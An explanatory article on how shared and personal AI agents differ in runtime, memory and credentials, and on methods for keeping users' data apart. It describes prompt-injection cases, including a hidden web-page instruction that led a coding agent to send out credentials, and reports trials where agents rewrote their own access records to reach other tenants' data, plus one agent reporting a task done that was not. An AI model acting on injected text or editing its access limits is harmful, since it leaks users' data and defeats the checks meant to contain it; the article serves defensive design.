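# Shared and personal AI agents: how the threats and the isolation differ

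## What distinguishes a shared agent from a personal agent?

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on their results. A tool is code that the program offers to the model, such as a calendar search, a database query or a command line. A shared agent, such as the support assistant on a shop's website, serves many users with the same code and often the same credentials or memory. A personal agent acts for one person. It has its own memory and uses access that the person has delegated to it, for instance to a mailbox or the files on a laptop.

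A firm that wants to give its 1,000 employees an assistant for mail, calendar and files can run one shared service or give each employee a separate agent. The two options differ in how much of a colleague's data an employee's requests can reach and in how much an attacker gains by taking over a single agent, though they may look identical on screen.

### How an agent handles a request

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks the assistant to move Thursday's supplier meeting to next week and tell the supplier. The message goes to the control loop, the program that sends prompts to the model and carries out the tool calls it returns. Developers often call this program a harness. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, and an office assistant would go through much the same ones.

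The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of the available tools, facts about the environment and the employee's message. It sends the prompt to a model server, which returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, in this case probably a search of Thursday's calendar. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The model's next replies might request a list of free slots, then a change to the calendar entry, then an email to the supplier. The loop stops when the model returns a message for the user and no tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before the loop stops.

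The model keeps nothing between these calls. Codex resends the conversation each time, and when the text nears the limit of what the model can read at once, the harness replaces it with a shorter version. Anything an agent appears to remember is therefore either in the prompt or in the agent's memory, which is the storage of past conversations, notes and files that the harness can add to the prompt.

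Some requests also need a computer to work on. If the employee wants a chart from a spreadsheet, the model may write a short program that has to run somewhere. It can run in a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, processes and networks the code can reach. OpenAI's *Sandbox Agents* recommends a sandbox when an agent has to manipulate files, run commands or resume earlier work, and advises developers not to use one when a short reply from the model is enough. A sandbox may also cover less than a user assumes. The Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool. Tools the user adds through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models, have to enforce their own limits.

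The harness, the memory and the sandbox can run on different machines. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that splits an agent into a harness, a sandbox and a session, which is a log of everything that has happened so far. Each part can fail or restart without the others. When an agent is split this way, "a separate agent for each user" no longer has an obvious meaning.

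### Runtime, state and authority

A firm can share an agent's runtime, state and authority among users or dedicate them to one user, and it can make this choice separately for each. The runtime is the process, container or machine that runs the agent's code. The state is the agent's memory, files and history. The authority is the set of credentials the agent acts with, which determines whose permissions apply. People who say "one user, one agent" may be referring to any of the three.

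Cloudflare's *Welcome to Agents Week* (2026) argues that each agent should get its own execution environment, which is infrastructure that Cloudflare sells. It compares ordinary web applications to a restaurant, where one kitchen serves many guests from a fixed menu, and agents to a personal chef, who may need different equipment for every meal. But the environments it recommends can start for a single request and disappear afterward. A dedicated runtime of this kind doesn't determine where the user's memory is stored or whose login the agent uses.

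A common runtime can also keep each user's state separate. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) presents SEAgent, an access-control framework that keeps a separate context, memory and record of tool calls for every user of one system. The paper claims that no user's actions can then affect another's state, which assumes that the tool responses a user receives follow from that user's own context and memory. That seems doubtful in an office, because two employees with access to the same folder can influence each other's agents through the documents in it. Still, separate contexts are a large improvement on a common one. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that the model interfaces they tested had no distinct roles for different end users, so they had to put everybody's messages into a single user role, with names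 attached. If two employees share a context this way, the model must infer from the names who may see what, because the message format doesn't enforce any access limits.

An agent usually gets its authority either from a service account, which is a login that belongs to a program, or from delegated sign-in, where each user grants the agent access under their own account. Prasad-MSFT (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, recommended delegated sign-in for any agent that employees use individually. Each employee's agent can then access only what that employee is allowed to access, and the logs show which employee it acted for.

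A system can be personal on one scale and shared on another. The firm could start 1,000 containers, one per employee, and give each the same service-account key, valid for every mailbox. That would look like a fleet of personal agents, but a break-in at any one container would expose all 1,000 mailboxes. Or the firm could run one shared process that uses the requesting employee's own token for each call. If an attacker manipulates the model during one employee's session, the damage should then be limited to that employee's mailbox, although a flaw in the process itself might expose every token it handles. For mail and calendar, authority is probably the most important scale, because the harm happens on the mail server, which the container doesn't protect.

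Two other agents help mark the ends of the range: a narrow customer-service agent that answers questions about orders, and a coding agent on a developer's laptop.

| Agent | Runtime | State | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-service agent | One service for all customers | A conversation per customer, common product documents | The company's own service credentials |
| Office assistant, one shared service | One service for 1,000 employees | One store, with records labelled by employee | A service account, or each employee's delegated sign-in |
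| Office assistant, one per employee | A container or machine each | Separate memory, files and history | Each employee's delegated sign-in |
| Coding agent on a laptop | The developer's own machine | The project and history on that machine | The developer's own logins and keys |

The customer-service agent can have wide access to customer records and still be fairly easy to reason about, because it offers only a few actions. The coding agent has one user and can reach almost everything on the laptop unless somebody limits it.

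In all four rows, the model normally runs on remote servers that many customers share. Codex runs on the developer's laptop but sends every model call over the network. A user can point it at a different server, including a private one, but 1,000 personal agents in one firm would most likely still call the same service. Through that service, a small amount of information can leak between users who have nothing else in common. While a model processes a prompt, it computes intermediate values for each token (a word or part of a word), and servers save these values for later requests that open with the same text. According to *Governing the KV Cache* (2026), servers look up the saved values by the text alone, regardless of who sent it. One customer could therefore infer from an unusually quick reply that another had recently sent the same opening, even if every employee's agent runs in its own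 container.

### The basic security terms

OpenClaw is an agent program that people install on their own machines, where it can use the shell, the browser, stored passwords and messaging apps. Its central process, the gateway, receives messages and routes them to one or more agents. A trust boundary is a line at which a system has to check one party's requests or data before they take effect. According to its *Security trust model*, OpenClaw supports one trust boundary per gateway, which means one person or a team whose members trust one another. Everyone who can message an agent that has tools shares that agent's authority. OpenClaw uses the session key, which tells conversations apart, only to route messages, and does not accept it as proof that someone may read a conversation. So if a manager and an intern both write to the same gateway, the design does not really protect either from the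 other.

Boundaries exist inside a single-user agent too. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies three in OpenClaw: where user input enters the program, where the program hands work to tools, and where it connects to the network. The survey *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) counts five for agents in general, including one between an agent and other agents. A boundary can also separate the model from its owner. A record in OSV (2026), a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes a weak check on which gateway settings OpenClaw's model could change. The developers replaced a list of forbidden changes with a short list of permitted ones, reasoning that the model is not a trusted party.

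A tenant is a user or organisation whose data and actions a system must keep separate from those of others on the same system. *Agent deployment models*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, uses the older terms "silo" for giving each tenant fully isolated resources and "pool" for having tenants share them. OpenClaw's *Multi-tenant hosting* describes a silo in which each tenant gets a "cell", a complete gateway in its own container with its own state and credentials. All three scales are then dedicated, but the tenants still share the host machine and its administrator, and must trust both. Who counts as a tenant depends on the point of view. To a cloud provider, the firm of 1,000 is a single tenant, but inside the firm, the payroll officer and the summer intern should be separate tenants.

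Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as data, or as a request that a user pastes in, and makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, explains that the user's request, web pages and emails all end up in one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, where a user persuades a model to say something its maker doesn't want it to say. In a prompt injection, the user is typically the victim. Willison relays an example that PromptArmor demonstrated against Antigravity, Google's coding environment. A web page posing as an integration guide contained instructions in one-pixel type. The model read them, collected credentials and code from the developer's workspace, and sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

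A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, makes it easy to create one by accident. Builders can connect a tool with their personal login, and Microsoft warns that the agent will then use that login for whoever is asking. Suppose a finance manager builds an expenses assistant this way and opens it to colleagues. An intern could get figures out of the manager's files just by asking. Microsoft (2026) includes agents shared with an entire organisation in a list of ten misconfigurations it commonly sees. Prompt injection also turns a personal agent into a confused deputy, letting an attacker use the owner's authority. The attacker may be anyone who can get text in front of the model.

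The blast radius of an agent is everything that an attacker could damage or disclose after fully compromising it. In Trilogy AI's *The Need For a Multi-Gateway OpenClaw Setup*, a practitioner describes auditing his own installation. One gateway held 14 secrets that all 15 of his agents could see, so his work agents had access to his private Telegram bot's token. He was the only user, so a personal agent can have a large blast radius without any failure to keep users apart.

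The lethal trifecta is Willison's name for three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data by prompt injection: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. His example is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and open pull requests (proposed code changes) that carried the private data out. The office assistant's mailbox supplies all three capabilities because it holds confidential mail, strangers can write to it, and the assistant can send replies.

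### Local and shared agents

Practitioners often use other terms for this distinction. Octopus Deploy, a vendor of deployment software, distinguishes "local" from "shared" agents. A local agent develops out of one person's workspace. Examples are a developer's coding agent, with its jumble of tools and personal credentials, and an OpenClaw installation that monitors email in the background. A shared agent does a specialised job, and a team has to test, deploy and support it like any other web application. The company borrows a comparison from system administration, where some servers are "pets", named and cared for individually, and others are interchangeable "cattle". Local agents are pets in this scheme, and hardly anyone thinks about how to recreate one.

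Octopus Deploy concludes that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents. A model takes in text and returns text, so there is little in it to contain. A shared agent affects the world only through its tools, which are typical web services that a firm can secure with its existing policies. A local agent, by contrast, has broad access to the command line, files and networks, and a sandbox lets its owner trust it less than they trust themselves.

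This seems right for the customer-service agent but goes too far as a general rule. An agent needs a sandbox when it has a tool that runs code the model has written, and plenty of shared services have such a tool. Octopus Deploy itself cites products from Amazon and Microsoft for isolating such code. The firm's shared assistant could do without a sandbox as long as it only calls the mail, calendar and file services. Once it writes and runs programs to chart people's spreadsheets, it needs one, and that sandbox also has to stop code run for one employee from reaching another's files.

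The word "local" also conflates where an agent runs with how many people it serves. An agent that a firm hosts in a data centre for one employee is personal but not local. An OpenClaw gateway on a team leader's desktop that five trusted colleagues write to is both local and shared. Location does affect what the agent can reach. Zhang and colleagues point out that agents like OpenClaw run with the full privileges of whoever launches them, and that no internal barrier contains a fault in one component. A fault could therefore put at risk any family photographs or saved browser passwords on the same machine. Moving the agent to a server removes its access to those but doesn't change its authority over the mailbox.

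One employee's personal agent can run on a different machine every hour, provided that its state and credentials are stored somewhere safe in the meantime. Anthropic's engineers at first kept the harness, session and sandbox in one container, so when the container failed, the session was lost. They then moved the session log and the harness out, which let them replace a container and continue the user's work from the log.

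## Why are developers giving each user a separate agent?

Most web applications serve many users from one running copy of a program. When more people arrive, the operator starts more copies, and any copy can answer any request because they all run the same code. In April 2026, Cloudflare argued that agents don't fit this pattern and summed up the alternative as "one user, one agent, one task". Cloudflare sells the infrastructure for that alternative. Its arithmetic contains a mistake, but its technical argument is mostly sound, though it supports a separate environment for each task more clearly than a separate agent for each person.

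### Why an agent needs its own environment

In a browser calendar, developers decide in advance which code runs after each click, so they can test those paths and measure how much memory and time each one takes. In an agent, the model chooses the next step after reading the result of the last one. Suppose two people in the purchasing department each ask the office assistant to check a supplier contract. One agent might fetch a single document and answer within seconds. The other might open forty old invoices, write a script to compare the prices and run it for ten minutes. The firm can't tell beforehand which kind of request it has received, and in a shared process one employee's long job could slow down everyone else's short ones.

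The script is also a security problem. No developer reads it before it runs, and if it runs in the same process as other users' data, it could damage or disclose that data. Agents write code because it saves calls to the model. Pai and Reznykova's *Project Think*, another Cloudflare post, gives the example of searching a hundred files, which takes a hundred round trips if the model calls a tool for each file but only one if it writes a program that reads them all. Code also shortens the list of tools in the prompt. Cloudflare's MCP server for its own platform offers the model two tools, one for searching and one for executing code, which take up about 1,000 tokens, compared with about 1.17 million for a separate tool for each operation.

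Agents also have more to keep while they work. A web shop can store a customer's basket in a database and keep nothing else in memory for that customer until the next click. An agent an hour into a task may have half-finished files, newly installed software and a browser logged in to a supplier's site. OpenAI offers developers a hosted container, an environment with its own files and processes that relies on the host machine's operating-system kernel. OpenAI's reasons include giving agents somewhere to put intermediate files and keeping large tables out of the prompt.

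According to TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*, Microsoft lets companies give an agent its own Windows machine in the cloud because many older applications have no interface that other software can use. The agent has to click through the windows as an employee would. A desktop session has one screen and one signed-in user, so two people's tasks can't easily share it.

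These are good reasons to separate tasks, but they don't require a separate environment for each person. Codex Cloud, which OpenAI announced in September 2026, gives each coding task an isolated environment (Shivam, 2026, *OpenAI DevDay 2026*). Pai and Reznykova suggest "one agent per customer", but also one per task or one per email thread. The case for a personal agent depends more on what the agent learns over time. After a few months, an assistant may have learned how the purchasing officer writes to suppliers, which invoices she worries about and which mail she ignores. That knowledge makes the agent more useful to her, but it is of little use to her colleagues, and they shouldn't see some of it.

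### Cloudflare's estimate of the cost

Cloudflare estimates about 24 million simultaneous sessions, assuming that about 15% of the "more than 100 million" knowledge workers in the United States use an agent at any given moment. But 15% of 100 million is 15 million. Reaching 24 million at that rate would require 160 million workers, roughly everyone in the country who has a job. *Cloudflare's Agentic Cloud*, an outside engineer's largely favourable analysis, repeats the 24 million without mentioning the discrepancy.

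Cloudflare then assumes that one server CPU can handle 25 to 50 users. At that rate, 24 million sessions would need 480,000 to 960,000 CPUs, which Cloudflare rounds to 500,000 to 1 million. The corrected number of sessions would need 300,000 to 600,000 CPUs. The first row below uses the stated number of workers, the second uses the number implied by 24 million sessions, and the others change one assumption at a time.

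| Workers | Share active at once | Sessions | CPUs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 15% | 15 million | 300,000–600,000 |
| 160 million | 15% | 24 million | 480,000–960,000 |
| 160 million | 1% | 1.6 million | 32,000–64,000 |
| 1 billion | 15% | 150 million | 3–6 million |

The mistake changes the result by a factor of only 1.6. The share of workers active at once matters far more, and Cloudflare gives no source for its 15%. In *The work now within reach*, OpenAI reports much higher usage by its research organisation, which used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. If an agent-workday means eight hours of running time, that comes to about 25 agent-hours per researcher per working day, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. But researchers at an AI company are about the heaviest users there are, so their usage is probably a poor guide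 to that of a payroll department.

Cloudflare also claims that the world is "orders of magnitude" short of the computing capacity needed for more than a billion knowledge workers to each run several agents. With one agent per worker and 15% of the agents active, a billion workers would need 3 to 6 million CPUs. With five agents each, they would need 15 to 30 million. Cloudflare doesn't compare these figures with the number of existing servers, so its arithmetic doesn't establish a shortage of that size.

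The estimate is part of an argument about which environment to use. In a later Cloudflare post, *Your agent needs a computer, not a container*, Carey and Carroll claim that there is nowhere near enough computing capacity for every company to give each of its users' agents a container. Cloudflare's alternative is the isolate, a separate memory space inside one language runtime. Cloudflare says an isolate starts in a few milliseconds and uses a few megabytes of memory, so it starts roughly 100 times faster than a container and is up to 100 times more memory-efficient. An isolate can't run arbitrary Linux programs, so Carey and Carroll combine the two: the agent works in an isolate and calls a container when a job needs one. They want agents to need a container for less than 10% of their work, but they give no measurement of how close real workloads come to that target.

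Oxide (2026), a company that sells cloud hardware, recommends a temporary virtual machine for each agent session. It concedes that virtual machines take seconds to start and occupy gigabytes, but prefers them because each has its own kernel. So both vendors recommend the kind of environment they sell. Cloudflare's strongest argument for isolates is their price, which is separate from how well they contain hostile code. If a session is cheap enough, a firm can give an agent to a receptionist who uses it twice a day. *Cloudflare's Agentic Cloud* suggests that most agent products so far have been coding assistants because an engineer's time is expensive enough to justify the cost of containers.

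### Hibernation

Personal agents are idle most of the time, and keeping a server on for an idle agent costs as much as keeping one on for a busy agent. Pai and Reznykova describe a way to avoid this cost. Each agent has a name and its own small database. While the agent is idle, the platform keeps the database but runs no program. When an email, a message or a scheduled alarm arrives, the platform starts the agent, loads its state and passes it the event. The agent handles the event and then stops running.

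In one example, 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, so on average 100 are running at any moment. Giving each agent a machine that never switched off would take 10,000 machines. The average is a good guide to the peak only if the agents wake independently. In that case, the number running would have a standard deviation of about 10 and would rarely exceed 130.

Office workers tend to use their agents at the same times, though. If each agent's 1% of the day, a little over 14 minutes, falls within the same eight working hours, an average of 300 agents run at once during those hours. If every agent also prepares a five-minute briefing at 8 a.m., all 10,000 run at once. Spreading the briefings over an hour would lower that to about 830, still more than eight times the original average of 100. A large platform can partly even this out, because its customers live in different time zones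 and have different routines. A firm that runs the agents on its own servers has to keep enough capacity for the peak or make some agents wait.

The two Cloudflare estimates also seem inconsistent. The forecast of 24 million sessions assumes that 15% of workers use agents at once, while the hibernation example assumes that 1% of agents are running. At 15%, 1,500 of the example's 10,000 agents would be running. The percentages may measure different things, since a session can be open while its agent sleeps, but in that case the forecast overstates how much hardware the sessions need.

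The comparison with 10,000 always-on machines is also too favourable to Cloudflare, because an operator can stop an idle container and restart it later. Cloudflare's own Sandboxes, which give an agent a full shell and file system, start on demand and resume where they left off, according to *Building the agentic cloud* (Lu and Wang, 2026). Pai and Reznykova's description of the marginal cost of a new agent as "effectively zero" can apply only while the agent is idle, because somebody has to pay for the model calls once it wakes.

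Still, if the firm with 1,000 employees hibernates idle agents and each agent is active 1% of the time, about 10 would be running on average, or 30 during working hours. The firm could then afford separate agents for people who seldom use them.

### Personal agents from 2025 to late 2026

OpenAI released an early example, ChatGPT agent, on 17 July 2025. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025) describes an agent that had its own virtual computer and that users started from a menu inside a conversation. OpenAI has since withdrawn it, and its *ChatGPT agent* help page directs people to a newer product, ChatGPT Work.

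The idea of a general personal assistant seems to have spread in early 2026 through tools for programmers. Pai and Reznykova credit the coding agents OpenClaw, Codex, Pi and Anthropic's Claude Code with changing how their team thought about agents. People had begun using these tools to manage calendars, negotiate purchases and file taxes. But the agents ran on a laptop or an expensive rented server, cost the same whether or not they were working, and needed someone to install and update them. By April, Cloudflare was also naming Claude Cowork, another Anthropic product, as a tool that made agents accessible to less technical users.

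The large consumer launches followed in September, when Meta released Muse in the United States on the 8th and OpenAI announced Dots on the 29th. Shivam (2026), in *Chatbots to always-on AI*, compares them with Google's Gemini Spark and explains that a cloud machine is appealing because the agent can keep working after its owner closes the app or switches off the phone, and can store files between sessions.

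| Product | Date | Where it runs | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent (OpenAI) | July 2025, since withdrawn | Its own virtual computer | The user who starts a task |
| OpenClaw | Spread in early 2026 | A machine that its owner provides | One person or a trusted team |
| Muse (Meta) | 8 September 2026 in the US | A dedicated virtual machine | One person |
| Dots (OpenAI) | 29 September 2026 | Its own cloud computer and browser | One person |
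| Gemini Spark (Google) | On offer by October 2026 | Google's cloud | One person |
| Windows 365 for Agents (Microsoft) | 2026, since extended | A managed Windows machine per agent | A company, through an agent with its own identity |

Meta and OpenAI both promise each user a dedicated machine. Shivam says only that Spark runs in Google's cloud, which could mean a machine for each user or one large service that keeps users' data separate. Users may not notice the difference, because both kinds of agent can keep working while the phone is off.

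Dots also show that a personal agent's workload can grow without new requests. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*, reports that an agent with no assigned task looks for ways to help, using read-only connections to its owner's apps. When one tester forgot to bill a publication, his agent noticed, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. An agent that looks for work will run much more than one that waits for messages, so hibernation saves less.

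Even if an agent has its own machine, other companies may not accept it as its owner's representative. Amazon blocked Muse from its marketplace, calling it an unauthorised agent and objecting to how it identified itself and handled customers' credentials. Meta disputed the security concerns and said Muse cannot see passwords or payment details.

People can already host a small agent for free, though it depends on capacity that somebody else pays for. Hackaday's *A Free Cloud AI* (2026) tested talorys, an open-source agent that users install in their own free Cloudflare accounts. It keeps notes, reminders and a task list, but cannot read email, connect to a calendar or search the web. When the reviewer asked for three recurring meetings, talorys got one right and put another on the wrong day. It then hit a Cloudflare rate limit and failed to create the third. After a later retry it reported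 success, but the meeting wasn't in the schedule.

### The case for sharing

flyingpenguin's *Cloudflare Agents Week* rejects the idea that serving many users from common infrastructure has become outdated. Its author compares it to sewers and fire departments, which cities share because separate ones for every household would be wasteful and worse. Security chiefs who ask how to run more agents, the author argues, should get the usual answer, which is to put more virtual machines or containers on the same hardware. The post accepts that isolates are cheaper. It objects that quick startup does nothing to establish who authorised an agent or what it may touch, and it promotes the author's own product, Wirken, as the missing piece.

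The objection is right about infrastructure. Cloudflare itself runs its customers' isolates on a shared network of machines. But agents on one server can still have separate memories and logins, so the objection refutes Cloudflare's slogan only if the slogan is read literally, to mean that sharing itself is the mistake. It does little to weaken the case for separate state and authority.

Even with cheaper isolates, a shared agent has the advantage that a firm can test it thoroughly once and then let everyone use it. OpenAI sells Presence, which organisations use to handle voice and chat conversations. Before launch, OpenAI expects the customer to write down policies and escalation paths, complete a security review, run simulations and release the agent in stages. Repeating that for each caller would make no sense, since a caller may only want to know where a parcel is. Each caller's conversation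 still needs its own state, but that state can be deleted after a few minutes.

Teams also want shared agents when they share the work. OpenAI, one of the main promoters of personal agents, keeps adding shared ones to its range. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that a team builds and shares within its organisation, and that can answer requests in Slack, a workplace messaging service. OpenAI has also previewed specialist agents for jobs such as invoice processing. An employer sets up each one with its own identity and credentials. The agent belongs to a job, and would presumably stay in place when the person who supervises it leaves the company.

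Some teams gain little from the change. *Cloudflare's Agentic Cloud* accepts the argument for one agent per user, but advises teams to keep their current setup if they already run coding assistants in containers on hardware they have paid for. It also warns that Cloudflare's tools for tracing what an agent did are less mature than those for Amazon's older service, Lambda. This would matter most to a firm trying to find out which of its 1,000 agents sent a wrong email.

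### Adoption so far

There are few direct counts of personal agents. OpenClaw had 341,000 stars on GitHub in April 2026, according to flyingpenguin, but a star is a bookmark and doesn't show that anyone runs the software. Arutz Sheva's *OpenAI משנה כיוון* (2026), relaying Reuters, gives about 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT and about 35 million for OpenAI's professional work tools, or about 3% as many. The 35 million figure probably overstates how many people had a personal agent from OpenAI, since the report came out on the day Dots launched.

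Access to Dots is also limited. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI、24時間働くAIエージェント「dots」発表* (2026) notes that the free plan and the cheaper Plus subscription did not include them at launch, and Playtech's *OpenAI lansează Dots, agenții AI care pot lucra singuri în cloud* (2026) reports that eligible plans come with a single Dot. Most uses of Muse are free, so Meta could reach many more people. In April 2026, Cloudflare was planning for tens of millions of simultaneous sessions, but its own figure for production agents built with its software, given by Pai and Reznykova, was "thousands".

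## How are users kept apart when they share one agent?

When 1,000 employees share one office assistant, one employee's data can turn up in another's answer, even without an attacker, if a programmer leaves a condition out of a database query. One employee's messages can also change what the assistant does for others, so a hostile colleague can interfere just by using it. Software companies have separated customers on shared systems for decades, and most of their methods also work for agents. But in an agent, a model fills in the details of every tool call, and prompt injection can change those details.

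### When the agent can reach more than the caller

If the shared assistant uses a service account that can open all 1,000 mailboxes, the mail server handles an intern's request the same way as the finance director's. The model's tool call then determines whose mail the intern sees.

Developers often add a tool parameter that names the tenant, and have the service check that the caller may access that tenant. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Stochastic Deputy* that this check is sound for an ordinary program, because an attacker would have to change the program's code or steal its credentials to make it name a different tenant. A prompt injection can make an agent do so without either. They call an agent a stochastic deputy if it holds more authority than the current request needs, may choose differently when given the same input twice, and receives instructions and data through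 the same channel. Tests can show that such an agent rarely picks the wrong tenant, but they can't show that it never will.

Their system manages hotels, and some of its users run several. Suppose one of them is working on one hotel's bookings when her agent reads a malicious email. The email can make the agent request another hotel's bookings, and the check passes because she is entitled to both. An executive assistant who handles mail for four directors would have the same problem.

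Baig and colleagues ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of them, the service had a working check on the tenant parameter and the model got a plausible reason to read data outside its task. The model tried to read the data in 26 of these trials, and the service returned it every time. In the other 15, the data stayed unread only because the model didn't try. When the researchers removed the parameter and took the tenant from the user's credential, the model could no longer make the request through a tool call. But the record of which tenants an agent could access was stored where the agent could change it, and in 12 of 56 trials agents got around the restriction by rewriting that record. The record therefore has to be signed, or kept somewhere the agent can't write to.

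Removing the tenant parameter has limited benefit for the hotel operator. The paper's formal security goal is to return only results the user is entitled to, and a tenant parameter with a working check already meets that goal. If her credential covers thirty hotels, an injected instruction may still reach all thirty. She gets the full benefit only if the system issues a credential limited to the hotel she is working on.

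### One request with token exchange

A better arrangement identifies the user outside the model and attaches that identity to every tool call. OAuth, a standard that lets a program use someone's account without their password, has an extension for this called token exchange (RFC 8693). Token exchange would handle the purchasing officer's request to move Thursday's supplier meeting as follows.

1. The officer signs in with the firm's identity provider, the service that manages employee logins. It issues a signed token that names her and is valid only for the assistant.
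2. The harness receives her message and the token, and checks the token's signature, intended recipient and expiry time. It puts the message in the prompt but keeps the token out, so nothing the model writes can change who is asking.
3. The model requests a change to the calendar entry. The harness sends the officer's token to the identity provider, along with proof of the assistant's own identity, and asks for a token for the calendar service.
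4. The identity provider checks that the assistant may act for her and issues a new, narrower token.
5. The calendar service verifies the new token and changes the entry only if both the officer and the assistant have permission. Its log names both.

The new token might contain these claims, as OAuth calls the statements inside a token:

| Claim | Example value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `sub` | The purchasing officer | Determines whose permissions apply |
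| `act` | The office assistant | Identifies the program acting for her |
| `aud` | The calendar service | Makes the token useless elsewhere |
| `scope` | Read and change events | Limits what the assistant can do |
| `exp` | Five minutes from now | Limits how long a stolen token works |

To email the supplier, the harness makes a second exchange to get a token valid at the mail server. AWS's *Building multi-tenant agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* calls this pattern delegation and recommends it over impersonation, in which the agent uses the officer's full identity. Under impersonation, an attacker who takes over the agent gets all of the officer's permissions in every connected system.

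Suppose the supplier's last email contained a hidden instruction to look up the finance director's meetings and include them in the reply. If the assistant uses its service account, `sub` is the assistant. The calendar service finds that the assistant may read all 1,000 calendars and returns the director's meetings. Its log shows only that the assistant read them. With the exchanged token, the calendar service refuses, because the officer has no access to the director's calendar. Token exchange keeps users apart but doesn't prevent prompt injection, so the attacker could still get the officer's own meetings.

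MongoDB's post *The Three Questions Agent Security Has to Answer* (2026) lists several ways token exchange still goes wrong. For example, a service may accept any validly signed token without checking its audience, or an agent may hand work to another agent without narrowing the scope. The database vendor also reports that more than one company it talked to runs agents on tokens that cover a whole tenant and can't guarantee that one user's request never crosses into another's.

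AWS's *Shared infrastructure, isolated tenants* describes an assistant for several clinics. Each user's signed token contains a clinic ID, but the tools read the clinic from a separate header (a labelled field attached to the request). They trust the header because the request has passed authentication, which proves who sent the request but not that the header is correct. The gateway that Baig and colleagues describe removes all such headers from incoming requests and reads the tenant only from the signed token.

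In the same example, clinics on the cheaper plan may open patient records only between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. The agent gets the hour from a clock tool and writes it into its request, where a policy checks it. An injected instruction to write "10" at midnight would get past the policy. This would do little harm, since the rule only separates a cheaper plan from a more expensive one, but a developer who let the agent write in a patient's or clinic's identity the same way would have a serious leak.

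### Missing filters and row-level security

Even when the agent has identified the user correctly, its tools can return rows that belong to someone else. In a shared database, a table of invoices usually has a column for the tenant that owns each row, and every query must filter on that column. If twenty tools each query thirty tables, programmers have 600 places to forget the filter. Baig and colleagues point out that a query without the filter causes no error and returns every tenant's invoices.

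Row-level security moves the condition into the database. When a tool opens a connection, trusted code sets the current tenant from the verified token. A rule on each table then compares every row with that value, so a query for all invoices returns only the current tenant's. The agent must not be able to change the value, particularly if it can write its own queries. Some databases can lock the value until the connection closes.

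For a database without this feature, Baig and colleagues describe giving the agent's account access only to prefiltered views of the tables, so that querying a table directly returns an error. If the firm can't change the database, it can route all queries through one module that always adds the condition. This is weaker, because code that bypasses the module can read every tenant's data, but the system they measured used this method.

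Their tests also showed that, for users entitled to several tenants, one way of writing the condition stopped the database from using its index and made queries take 57 times as long. Rewriting the condition fixed this where the tenant column had an index. During development, they found that their code accepted tenant numbers written in Arabic-Indic or Devanagari digits, so an administrator could have created two groups that looked different but gave access to the same tenant.

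The best-known leak of this general kind happened at Asana, a project-management software company. On 1 May 2025, Asana released an MCP server that let customers' AI tools read and change their Asana data. According to UpGuard (2025), the first version seems to have contained a bug that could show users data from other organisations. Asana found the bug 34 days later, on 4 June, and took the server down. Nudge Security reports Asana's estimate of about 1,000 affected customers and lists task details, comments and uploaded files among the data at risk. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had exploited the bug or that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. The server came back on 17 June. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) notes that Asana reset every connection, so customers had to reconnect manually.

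Asana's incident report doesn't describe the coding error, as Lyons reported in The Register, so it's uncertain which defence would have prevented the leak. If a query lacked its tenant condition, row-level security would have stopped the leak. But if the server attached the wrong organisation to a request, the database would have applied the rule for that organisation. In that case, Asana would have needed to take the organisation from the user's signed token on each call. A cache that returned one organisation's saved results to another would have needed a different fix. None of these errors comes from the model's behaviour, so a better model wouldn't have helped.

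A firm can test for such leaks before launch. *Securing the Agent (2026)* invents three departments (finance, engineering and legal) and gives each 100 documents on partly overlapping topics. It then sends 300 queries that ask for another department's documents and counts how many return at least one of those documents. It also sends 300 legitimate queries, which matters because a system that returned nothing would never leak. Even if none of 300 independent queries leaked, the true leak rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence.

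### Silo, pool and bridge

Row-level security separates tenants in a pool, where they share resources. In a silo, each tenant already has its own resources. AWS's *SaaS partitioning models* explains that pooled storage needs a partitioning key, such as the tenant column in the invoice table. AWS's *The bridge model* describes a third pattern that mixes silo and pool. In its example, all tenants share one web front end, but each has its own application code and storage behind it.

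A firm can choose differently for each part of an agent:

| Part | Silo | Bridge | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | A set for each tenant | Some agents per tenant, others common | One set for all tenants |
| Database | An instance for each tenant | A schema, or separate group of tables, for each tenant | Common tables with row-level security |
| Workflows | A complete version for each tenant | Common steps that call tenant-specific ones | One version for all tenants |

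AWS's terms are not entirely consistent. It calls the mixed arrangement of agents "hybrid", but its database guidance uses "bridge" for giving each tenant its own schema, which is closer to a midpoint between silo and pool than to a mixture of the two.

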